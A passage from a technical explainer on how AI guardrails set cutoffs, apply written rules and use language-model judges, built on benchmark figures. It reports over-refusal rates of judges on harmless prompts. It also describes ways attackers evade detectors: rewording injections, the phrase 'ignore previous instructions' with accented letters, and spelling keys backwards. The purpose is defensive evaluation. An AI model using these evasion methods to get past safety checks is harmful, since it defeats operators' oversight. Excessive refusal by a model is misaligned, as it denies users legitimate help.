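At the 5% setting, the filter blocked 35 of the 100 attacks. Twenty-three attacks both succeeded and got through, compared with the roughly 18 expected from multiplying the 27% success rate by the 65% overall miss rate. A randomly chosen successful attack had only a 22% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen failed one.

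One plausible reason is that the score and the model's refusals depend on similar signs of harm. An openly harmful request gets a high score, but the model also tends to refuse it. Disguising the request so that the model answers it may also lower the score. Luo and colleagues offer a related explanation as a hypothesis, since their tests don't identify the cause.

The filter is still better than none. It stopped four of the 27 successful attacks, about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have if it blocked the same share of harmless prompts. Because so few attacks succeeded, the difference between 14.8% and 42.5% is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 9 to 45 percentage points. An automated judge decided which attacks succeeded. A second judge counted only 14 successes, but the successful attacks again tended to score lower than the failed ones.

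The reversal did not appear in every test. With Mistral as the guarded model, the score ranked successful and failed attacks about equally. Llama Guard, a separate guard model, also showed no reversal on the 100 requests, and on another collection of jailbreaks it ranked successful attacks somewhat higher than failed ones. But on a set of stronger attacks against Llama, 92% of the successful ones passed the internal filter at the 5% setting.

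How well a method detects successful attacks seems to depend on what its score measures. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five methods that look for signs of prompt injection inside two open models. PIShield, which learns to recognise that an injection is present, separated harmless texts from failed attacks better than from successful ones. On Qwen3.6, its AUROC was 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's instructions, did the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. Gupta and Tembey set no cutoffs, so these figures don't show how many attacks either method would block.

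Operators can also train a score directly on attack outcomes. Luo and colleagues' score separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.930 on their 100 requests. This fell to 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a collection of more varied jailbreaks, so such a score also needs testing on new attacks. With any score, operators can run their test attacks on the model with the guardrail turned off, then report detection separately for the attacks that work.

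### A low false positive rate can be a warning

Luo and colleagues also tested how well frozen cutoffs carry over to other texts. When they set the cutoff for a nominal false positive rate of 0.1% or 1%, it was higher than every score in the set of jailbreak requests, so the filter blocked none of them. They had set the cutoff using harmless prompts from a different collection, whose scores fell in a different range.

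In a separate test with 500 harmless prompts, a cutoff set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 1.2% of similar ones. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts, but it also caught only 3% of harmful ones. A cutoff reset for that collection would have caught 25%. An operator who sees the false positive rate fall well below its target should therefore check how many harmful prompts the guardrail still catches.

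Moving the cutoff helped when the score still ranked texts well. On WildJailbreak, where AUROC was 0.85, a new cutoff raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.664. On Chinese translations, moving the cutoff lowered F1 slightly, from 0.731 to 0.719. When the researchers encoded both the harmful and the harmless prompts, AUROC fell to about 0.5, and no cutoff could have separated the two groups.

### Raising the attacker's cost

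A defender can argue that a cutoff doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. The detector in the browser test raised the average number of attempts attackers needed from about 10 to 17. Anthropic's paid attackers needed about 113,000 queries to find each high-risk vulnerability, against classifiers that refused less than 0.04% of production traffic.

Avoiding detection can also make an attack less effective. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections and kept the versions each detector scored lowest. The miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model and from 64.8% to 86.8% for the Protect AI detector. But the share of injections that worked fell from 38.5% to 15.4% for the versions chosen against Prompt-Guard-2 and to 19.8% for those chosen against the Protect AI detector.

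After rewording, 15.4% of the injections both passed Prompt-Guard-2 and worked, and 16.5% did so for the Protect AI detector. In Biswas's larger test on the same target model, the rates for the original injections were 23% and 29%, so this attacker would probably have done better without rewording anything. Biswas treats the reworded injections' rates as a lower bound, since a more capable attacker could select versions that both pass and work.

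Defenders can also adapt by retraining their detectors. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compares a detector trained on one month of data with one retrained every week. At low false positive rates, the one-month detector caught 95.8% to 98.0% of later jailbreaks, and the weekly one caught 99.7% to 99.8%. The weekly detector did about as well when trained on its own labels as on real ones. The test covers gradual change in jailbreaks but not an attacker targeting this particular detector.

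Action against accounts can make evasion much harder still, because it limits the number of tries. Kramár and colleagues suggest supplementing their probes with user-level measures. If a guardrail misses 5% of attempts and the operator closes an account at its third flag, the attacker fails if the first three attempts are all flagged. Assuming independent attempts, the attacker has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of at least one success per account, compared with 64% for someone who can make 20 attempts.

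A simple count of flags would also affect harmless users. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 8% of harmless users would have at least three flags after 1,000 exchanges. If the operator counts only flags within 20 consecutive exchanges, the chance of at least three in any run of 20 is about one in a million. But false flags often cluster. A chemistry teacher whose harmless exchanges are flagged 5% of the time would reach three flags in about 8% of such runs, so a person should review the exchanges before the operator closes an account.

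How much closing flagged accounts slows attackers depends on how easily they can open new ones. Attackers can also avoid flags by practising on their own copy of a public detector or by spreading their attempts over time. Closing accounts does little against prompt injections hidden in web pages, because the flagged account belongs to the victim.

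## Using written rules instead of a cutoff

A rule-based guardrail acts when a text or an action meets written conditions. These can be blocked words or patterns, matches with known files, steps in a scripted dialogue, or limits on the tools an AI agent may use. In principle, such rules need no cutoff, but many systems sold as rule-based contain one.

### One request through a rule and a classifier

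*Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, runs two guardrails on a chatbot user's question about how to turn off a webcam filter. Both use NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to language models.

The first guardrail is a list of 35 regular expressions, which are text patterns. One matches "turn off" followed by "filter" or a similar word, with an optional "the", "any" or "all" in between. The question contains "turn off the filter", so the guardrail blocks it. The second guardrail is the Protect AI detector that Biswas tested, with a cutoff of 0.5. It scores the question below 0.5 and lets it through.

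The rule makes the worse decision here, but its mistake is easier to explain and correct. The operator can name the pattern responsible, and an auditor can search old conversations for every text that changing it would affect. The operator can't easily tell which words produced the classifier's score. Both guardrails, if unchanged, give the same result for the same text every time, but a person can predict the rule's decision on a new text by reading the pattern.

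The error rate is still unpredictable, because the operator knows which phrase the rule blocks but not how many customers will ask about webcams. Changing the pattern to require "your filter" would let this question through, along with any attack that uses "the filter" instead. A list of patterns therefore also has an operating point, which the operator moves by changing individual patterns.

Red Hat tried 13 prompts in all:

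| Prompts | Blocked by the patterns | Blocked by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ordinary questions | 0 | 0 |
| 3 openly worded attacks | 3 | 3 |
| 4 less direct attacks | 0 | 3 |
| 4 harmless prompts that contain a listed pattern | 4 | 0 |

The last two groups were meant to expose the patterns' weaknesses, so the classifier's lead comes partly from the test's design. Red Hat also warns that 13 prompts are too few to draw conclusions from.

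### Tests of rules and classifiers on the same data

Few studies directly compare written rules with cutoffs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guardrail set-ups on nine kinds of attack in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, but none was a plain keyword filter. The closest was SmoothLLM, which they class as rule-based. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and uses keywords to check the model's answers for a successful jailbreak. It let through 2% of attacks that rely on a fragile string of odd characters, but 49% of attacks on average.

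Three papers from 2026 compare pattern lists with classifiers for detecting prompt injection. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) used synthetic documents of the kind a chatbot might retrieve to answer a question. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used 3,918 prompts, mostly from public collections. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) used 524 texts in four languages. The table lists the papers in that order, and some of its false positive rates are calculated from other published figures.

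| Texts | Guardrail | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| | Protect AI | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| | Prompt Guard, 86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Mostly public prompts | Patterns | 3.5% | 0% |
| | Protect AI | 85.8% | about 4.6% |
| | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 36.9% | almost 0% |
| Texts in four languages | 75 patterns | 14.1% | not stated |
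| | Corll's linear classifier | 96.0% | 11.2% |
| | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 44.4% | 5.1% |

The patterns' detection rate ranges from 3.5% to 68.8%, so written rules have no typical detection rate. Both the pattern lists and the attacks differ between studies. Rai's attacks came from a language model that drew on a limited set of techniques, including stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a pattern list is well suited to catch. The researchers also had little reason to perfect their patterns, because Rai and Corll were presenting their own classifiers, and Shire and Kim describe their list as a lower bound, not a serious competitor. A security team that updates its patterns every week might do considerably better.

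Corll's figures for the patterns are also inconsistent. The paper reports a precision of 99.2% on the same test set as the classifiers. That set has 248 attacks, so the patterns' detection rate of 14.1% means 35 correct flags. A single false flag would lower precision from 100% to 97.2%, so 99.2% is impossible, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong or come from other data.

Shire and Kim's pattern list flagged none of the 1,848 harmless prompts in the main test, but it flagged 22.9% of a second set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar topics. It caught only 3.5% of attacks. On the second set, Protect AI's detector flagged 21.6% of prompts and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. But they show that an operator whose users are programmers or security staff can't assume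 that a pattern list will raise few false alarms, despite the reputation of such lists.

### Speed and rewording

In Corll's and Rai's tests, the patterns took less than a millisecond per text. Speed matters most at very large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for hidden instructions using 3,963 keyword phrases, because machine-learning detectors would have needed too much computing power. In Corll's test, the small Prompt Guard 2 model took 109 milliseconds per text on average. At that speed, one machine checking one page at a time would need about four years for 1.2 billion pages, compared with less than two weeks at a millisecond each. However, the keyword search misses any injection that contains none of the listed phrases.

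For a chatbot, speed is a weaker argument for rules. Corll's linear classifier, which adds up learned weights for short strings of characters, also runs in under a millisecond and caught almost seven times as many attacks as the patterns. But at its normal cutoff, it flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote attacks. A stricter cutoff reduced this to 12.3%.

The usual objection to patterns is that attackers can evade them by rewording. In Red Hat's first example, a rule blocks "Ignore all previous instructions" but allows the same sentence with "Ignóre". An operator can prevent this by converting accented letters to plain ones before matching. Different wording is harder to catch because someone has to think of each variant in advance. None of the three comparisons runs the same attacks through the patterns before and after rewording, so they don't measure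 how much rewording reduces detection. Classifiers can also miss reworded attacks, as Biswas's injections showed.

### Numbers inside the rules

Some guardrails look like rules but apply a cutoff. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* gives an example of a NeMo flow, a short script that determines what the chatbot does next, which refuses a request if OpenAI's service flags it or scores it above 0.5 for violence. An auditor can't tell from the script which texts it blocks, because that depends on OpenAI's classifier. A later example in the same guide uses 0.8 for violence, 0.7 for harassment and 0.6 for hate, without giving reasons. The flows in NVIDIA's *ActiveFence* and *GCP Text Moderations* block a text if its highest score in any category is above 0.85 and 0.80, respectively.

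NeMo's jailbreak "heuristics" are also cutoffs. Both use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains where the default numbers come from:

| | Length divided by perplexity | Perplexity of the start or end |
|---|---|---|
| What it flags | Long, predictable prompts | Strings of odd characters added to a prompt |
| Default cutoff | 89.79 | 1845.65 |
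| Origin of the cutoff | Mean for a set of jailbreaks | Second-lowest value among 50 attacks |
| Attacks caught | 31.19% | 49 of 50 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 7.44% | 0.04% |

The mean is an odd choice of cutoff because a few very high values pull it up, so fewer than a third of the jailbreaks exceed it. In the service with a million exchanges a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, the first heuristic would produce about 74,000 false flags and 312 correct ones, a precision of 0.4%. The second heuristic looks much better, but NVIDIA set its cutoff at the second-lowest of 50 values, which guarantees a detection rate of 49 out of 50 on that sample. New attacks could score lower. NVIDIA also warns that both heuristics produce significantly more false positives on computer code and languages other than English.

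Similarity limits are easier to overlook. In a scripted dialogue, the operator writes example messages and the chatbot's reply to each. Users rarely type the exact example, so NeMo can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the closest example. According to NVIDIA, the software can fall back on a default intent if the similarity is below a set limit, so which script applies can depend on that limit.

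Such a limit is meaningful only for the model that produces the embeddings. *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a guide to software called AISIX, uses a limit of 0.47 in its example and tells readers not to copy it. That number only separates the guide's two test requests when used with one embedding model. An operator who switches to another model has to choose the limit again, as with a probe after a model update.

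A rule that counts something also has a cutoff. A rule that blocks a message with three listed words has a cutoff of three, and so does a rule that closes an account at its third flag.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) combines several fixed thresholds in what it calls a "policy rule engine". The engine applies a cutoff of 0.5 to scores from Llama Guard 2, a limit of 0.85 on how closely an answer may resemble the chatbot's secret instructions, and a limit of 0.40 on changes in meaning. The last limit is based on only 200 pairs of harmless answers.

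### When the forbidden thing can be stated exactly

Rules work best when the policy names a string, a file or an action. An operator who doesn't want a chatbot to reveal access keys can write a pattern that matches their format. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes pattern checks that detect passwords, secrets and access keys without calling a language model. A classifier would add uncertainty about something the operator can specify completely. But the pattern matches only keys written in that format, so someone who persuades the model to spell a key backwards will get it past the check.

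To detect known files, software can compute a file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and compare it with a list of known files' hashes. An exact match is almost never a coincidence, so false positives come mainly from mistakes in the list. But changing a single pixel of an image produces a different hash. Systems that also recognise slightly altered images measure how far apart two codes are, so they again need a cutoff for what counts as a match.

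The case for rules is strongest when they limit what a system can do. If the software around an AI agent that summarises a user's email lets it read messages but never send or delete them, an instruction hidden in a message can't make it send anything, however it is worded and even if nobody recognises the attack. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* explains that flows in NeMo can control when the chatbot carries out an action.

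The case against is that useful agents need powerful tools. An assistant that answers email has to be able to send it. The operator can restrict it to addresses inside the company, but that rule would allow both a correct reply and one that forwards the payroll to a colleague. Tightening the rule also stops some legitimate work each time, and the operator should count those refusals the same way as false positives.

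Even technical rules can depend on context. NVIDIA's *Agentic Security* describes rules that look for program code, database commands and web scripts in a model's output. Each rule lists strings to look for and a logical condition for combining them. NVIDIA recommends the rule for Python code when other software will run the output. The same code is harmless, and often wanted, when a person has asked to see it. In one tutorial, NVIDIA says a request for a script that fetches weather data is likely to trigger the check.

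The *Agentic Security* guide sends almost the same request, but its sample output is the complete script. The guide says operators must add the check to the list of output flows, but its own example omits that line, which may be why nothing was blocked. A rule that is easy to read can still be switched off by accident, so operators should test it with text it ought to block.

### When the decision depends on meaning

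"Delete all previous output" is normal in a software manual and suspicious in a news article that a chatbot has just retrieved. Rai built 120 pairs of this kind, with the same sentence in a harmless and a harmful document, and counted how often each guardrail judged both correctly:

| Guardrail | Both documents correct |
|---|---|
| Rai's small language model | 75.0% |
| Protect AI | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 26.7% |
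| Patterns | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard, 86M | 9.2% |

A pattern that matches only the shared sentence classifies both documents the same way, so the list's few successes must come from matching other words nearby. But two of the classifiers did little better than the list or even worse, so replacing rules with a classifier doesn't by itself solve the problem. Rai's model also had an advantage, because it was trained on data made by the same process as the test data.

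Some attacks contain nothing a pattern could match. Neither Rai's patterns nor the trained model was built to check facts, and on 300 passages that plant false facts for a chatbot to repeat, the patterns caught none and the model caught 0.7%.

Written rules are still useful. When a new jailbreak phrase spreads online, an operator can block it within minutes, while retraining a classifier takes examples and time. The operator can also explain the block to a customer who complains. But each pattern can also block harmless messages that match it, and the list tends to grow because people add patterns after missed attacks but rarely have a reason to remove old ones.

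### Combining rules with scores

Red Hat suggests applying patterns before a classifier, so that the patterns stop obvious attacks quickly. This saves little computing power when harm is rare. If the patterns block 1% of traffic, the classifier still has to score the other 99%.

If either the written rules or the detector can block a text, the combination catches at least as many attacks as the better of the two alone, and at most the sum of both. The result depends on how often both flag the same text. The same limits apply to false positives. In Shire and Kim's test, adding the pattern list to Protect AI's detector could raise detection from 85.8% to at most 89.3%. On the harmless prompts about security and similar topics, it would raise false positives from 21.6% to between 22.9%, the rate for the patterns alone, and 44.5%.

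An operator can avoid much of this problem by sending text that matches a pattern to a slower check instead of blocking it. A match then works like a first-stage score above a low cutoff. Limits on actions are easier to combine with classifiers, because they still hold when the classifier misses an attack or stops running. According to NVIDIA, if NeMo can't reach its jailbreak detector, it lets the request through and records the failure only in a log.

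The operator can decide whether a pattern belongs in such a system by counting the attacks that only that pattern catches and the harmless texts that only it flags. If the classifier already blocks every attack the pattern catches, the pattern adds nothing to detection, and any harmless texts that only it flags are a reason to delete it.

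## Using a model's judgment instead of a cutoff

If a decision depends on meaning, an operator can give a language model the text and a written policy to judge it by. The judge model may reason about how the policy applies before returning a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The operator writes a policy instead of choosing a numerical cutoff, but the judge still misses some harmful texts and flags some harmless ones.

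### How a judge reaches a verdict

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open judge models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts them with ordinary classifiers, which learn only from thousands of examples that developers have labelled according to a policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models receive the policy itself along with each text. A gaming forum could therefore write down which posts about cheating it wants to find, without first collecting labelled posts.

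The instructions differ between judges. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read policies, gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy as the developer's instructions and the conversation as the user's message. *AdaGuard* (2026) prompts the judge to check the text against each numbered policy separately.

NVIDIA makes smaller judges, with 4 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* gives the example of a technical support chatbot that must not offer financial advice. A user thanks the chatbot for help with a printer and then asks which stocks to buy. The judge writes two sentences of reasoning, which mention the ban, and returns "harmful". Here "harmful" means only that the message breaks the operator's policy.

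NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a newer model that can also read images. In one example, a user asks about supplements to reduce cholesterol. The question is unsafe under NVIDIA's default policy but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice. With a scored classifier, the operator would have to raise a cutoff to let this question through, which would also let through other texts with similar scores.

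### What a written policy makes possible

OpenAI uses an internal judge called Safety Reasoner, whose policies it can change faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a stricter policy and adjusts it after seeing how people use the model.

A judge can also take account of who is asking. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, tested this by presenting each action proposed by an AI agent twice, once alone and once with a note on the user's preferences that changed the right decision. GPT-5.5 was right 69.6% of the time without the notes and 52.2% with them. Safety Sentry, a judge the researchers trained on such notes, scored 88.4% and 87.0%. A general model may thus fail to use relevant context even when it receives it.

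The model's written reasons help an operator find unclear passages in a policy, but they aren't a reliable record of why a text was blocked. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. Na had a reasoning guard model write its reasoning several times for the same input. The verdict differed between two attempts in only 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images. Much of the reasoning may therefore have little influence on the decision.

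### How accurate judges are

OpenAI tested its judges on several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the judge applied every policy correctly. It also measured F1 on two public datasets:

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
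| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column look worse than they are. A judge that applied each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right in only about 48% of cases, if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be worth the effort for complex risks.

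Reasoning seems to help most when the policy is unfamiliar. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), NVIDIA researchers Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning. Average F1 on standard safety tests was 84.1% with reasoning and 83.2% without. On custom policies, it was 87.8% with reasoning and 84.5% without.

The results for Nemotron 3.5 are less clear. NVIDIA reports F1 scores for nine custom policies with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the score for five policies, lowered it for three and left one unchanged, and the average hardly changed. F1 rose from 72% to 83% for a game developer's policy but fell from 86% to 73% for a film producer's. An operator should therefore test both modes on its own policy.

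### What judges cost in time and money

A reasoning judge is slower because it generates its reasoning one token at a time. In Na's test, the reasoning guard generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.1 seconds. ResponseGuard, which gives a score without generating text, took 0.068 seconds on the same kind of hardware. Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds to review each action, compared with 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard 3. The agent took 3.75 seconds per step, so Safety Sentry's review made each step about 42% longer.

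Shortening the reasoning avoids much of the processing time it adds. Sreedhar and colleagues found that full reasoning, about 300 tokens long, increased the average processing time per text by 170.7%, while a single sentence increased it by 34.9%. With one sentence, F1 stayed at 84.1% on standard tests but fell from 87.8% to 85.4% on custom policies. They processed many texts at once on eight GPUs, so these figures are a better measure of the computing required than of how long one user waits.

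The cost depends heavily on the length of the policy, because the judge rereads it for every text. OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for both reading and writing. For the service with a million exchanges a day, reading a policy and exchange totalling 1,000 tokens would cost $200 a day. Writing 300 tokens of reasoning each time would add $60, while writing one 15-token sentence would add $3. A hosted model may also become unavailable. According to OpenRouter, no provider has served this one since November 30, 2026.

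At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to find texts about topics such as biology and self-harm, and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. This first stage needs a low cutoff, as in the two-stage guardrails described earlier. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the user is already receiving the answer and intervenes afterwards, so the user waits less but may read some unsafe text.

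*Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a classifier that picks the relevant section from an editable tree of policies and then classifies the text. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average. In a test on AI agents, its permission check took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language-model judge. The researchers observed no policy violations with either one, so the test doesn't show which is safer.

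### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares judges with other guard models on the same 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which developed four of the 15 guard models compared. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

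| Dataset | Prompts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real chatbot prompts, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, 200 unsafe ones |

The main result is each model's average F1 across the three datasets. Artificial Analysis separately reports recall (the detection rate) and specificity (the share of safe prompts a model allows). A specificity of 95% means an over-refusal rate, or false positive rate, of 5%.

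The average F1 is hard to interpret because the datasets have different shares of harmful prompts. A model with 90% recall and 95% specificity would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest but 70% on ToxicChat. Operators should look at recall and specificity first, since they can combine these with the share of harmful prompts in their own traffic.

Artificial Analysis doesn't state a numeric cutoff for any of the 15 models. It converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", including answers from models that can also give a score. For OpenAI's moderation service, it doesn't say whether it used the flags or applied its own cutoff to the scores. Each model was therefore tested at only one operating point, and a model with a poor default may do better at another cutoff. Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B, which is also in this benchmark, had its highest F1 at a cutoff of about 0.1 on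 their data.

The benchmark also doesn't test how well judges follow different policies. For gpt-oss-safeguard and two other models that accept custom policies, Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy per type of model and used it on all three datasets. The people who labelled those datasets used different definitions of harm, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about the policy. Artificial Analysis lists custom policies, AI agents and longer conversations as subjects for future benchmarks.

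The latency test sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time. Fourteen models ran on the company's own servers, with no network delay, while OpenAI's service ran on OpenAI's servers. The test doesn't cover heavy traffic, when a judge that writes long reasoning may make other requests wait.

Mozilla.ai has tested two of the same judges, and reports the results in its documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard* and *Nemotron Content Safety*. Here are their false positive rates next to those of HarmAug-Guard, the small classifier with a default cutoff of 0.5:

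| Harmless prompts | gpt-oss-safeguard | Nemotron reasoning judge | HarmAug-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 10.0% | 26.0% | 3.6% |
| OR-Bench | 43.9% | 67.4% | 28.8% |

Both judges flagged more of these deliberately difficult prompts than the classifier did. The judges may also catch more harmful texts, and gpt-oss-safeguard's rates could change under a different policy. But a model that can read a policy and explain its verdict can still raise many false alarms.

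### A verdict without a usable score

Mozilla.ai's software leaves the score field empty for both judges because they return only a verdict. Each judge still has an operating point, which anyone can measure by running it on labelled texts and counting the misses and false flags. However, the operator can't move that point in small steps.

Suppose a guardrail flags 2% of harmless exchanges, and the operator can accept only 1%. If the guardrail gives a useful score, the operator can raise the cutoff until half the false flags disappear, then count how many more attacks get through. The operator of a guardrail that gives only a verdict has to rewrite the policy and rerun the whole test. The new version might flag 1%, but it might also flag 0.2% or 3%.

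An operator who runs the judge locally can often use the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe" as a score. This didn't work well for the reasoning guard that Na tested. Its scores were almost all near 0 or 1, and it lost most of its detection ability when the false positive rate was limited to 1%.

For example, suppose 85% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones score almost exactly 1, and the rest score almost exactly 0. Cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 then all catch 85% of harmful texts and flag 5% of harmless ones. To flag only 1% of harmless texts, the operator has to place the cutoff among the scores near 1, which differ only after many decimal places. If those differences don't separate harmful from harmless texts, the new cutoff removes four-fifths of both the false flags and the correct ones, so detection falls from 85% to 17%.

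Na trained ResponseGuard on the same texts and labels as the reasoning guard but left out the written reasoning. Its scores were well calibrated and took intermediate values that a cutoff can separate. It was about as accurate as the reasoning guard, with an average F1 of 77.3% on answers, compared with 76.6%. On prompts, the reasoning guard scored higher, at 78.7% compared with 75.9%, mainly because it did better on images.

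Because ResponseGuard's less confident judgments are more often wrong, an operator can send those cases elsewhere. When Na removed the less confident half of the cases, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. ResponseGuard is also fast enough to check an answer after every sentence. With a cutoff of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. An operator can use the scores to look for a better balance, but someone still has to choose the cutoff.

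Na compared only one reasoning guard with ResponseGuard, and the two use different base models, so the test doesn't prove that reasoning caused the extreme scores. But Na notes that Chegini and colleagues reported a similar loss for reasoning models in 2025.

An operator can also get a score from a judge by running it ten times and counting the "unsafe" verdicts, but this takes ten times as much computation and helps little if nearly all the verdicts agree. Another way is to ask the judge directly for a risk score from 0 to 100, as in one *SafePyramid* prompt. The operator then needs a cutoff again, and has to check whether a score of 70 means anything different from 60.

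### The cutoff between acting and asking

Safety Sentry reviews each action that an AI agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. A single cutoff separates the first two decisions. The model gives each decision a probability, and software applies these steps:

1. If refusing is at least as probable as each of the other two decisions, refuse.
2. Otherwise, calculate q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)).
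3. If q is at least as high as the cutoff, execute the action. If not, ask the user.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.54 for executing, 0.36 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. Then q is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6. The agent executes if the cutoff is 0.5 and asks the user if it is 0.68. The operator can't use this cutoff to make the agent refuse more often.

On the main test data, a cutoff of 0.68 gave the lowest sum of two error rates: the share of safe actions on which the judge asked needlessly, and the share of doubtful actions that it executed without asking. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues chose the cutoff on other data, got 0.65 and kept it for the final tests. One of these covered an email service that was absent from the training data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the same information but no special training:

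| Judge | Needless questions | Missed questions | Needless questions, new service | Missed questions, new service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, cutoff 0.65 | 4.6% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% | 30.9% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Safety Sentry's error rates rose on the new service even though the cutoff was the same. GPT-5.5 went from asking too rarely to asking too often. Its provider doesn't give users the probabilities needed for a cutoff, so an operator could correct this only by changing the instructions. These rates are rough because the new service contributed only 198 actions.

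The best cutoff also differed between services, at 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues see a pattern of higher cutoffs for riskier services. But they chose each cutoff to minimize the sum of the two error rates, which ignores how much damage a wrong action does. With only three services, the order could be a coincidence. An operator who considers an exposed password much worse than a needless question still has to account for that when choosing a cutoff.

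### Whether a judge gives the same verdict twice

A fixed classifier with a fixed cutoff normally makes the same decision each time it receives the same text. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether language models used as safety judges are also consistent. They gave five models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and first repeated identical requests three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to reduce random variation.

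The researchers then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to a separate section at the front. Three people had to agree that each new version meant the same as the old one. Finally, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes, reworded policy | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient policy |
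|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

"Extra" means beyond the disagreement between identical runs, and the third column averages all three kinds of rewording. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the test, changed no more verdicts after a rewording than between identical runs. With the other four judges, tidying up a policy's wording could unintentionally change the error rates. Even adding a version number and similar details to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

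In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges reacted more strongly to real changes in a policy than to meaningless rewording. The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, while no kind of rewording changed more than about 10% beyond the normal variation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to both. The judges clearly follow the policy, but not precisely enough for small adjustments. Half the records in the main dataset were deliberately ambiguous, so clear-cut traffic may produce fewer changes.

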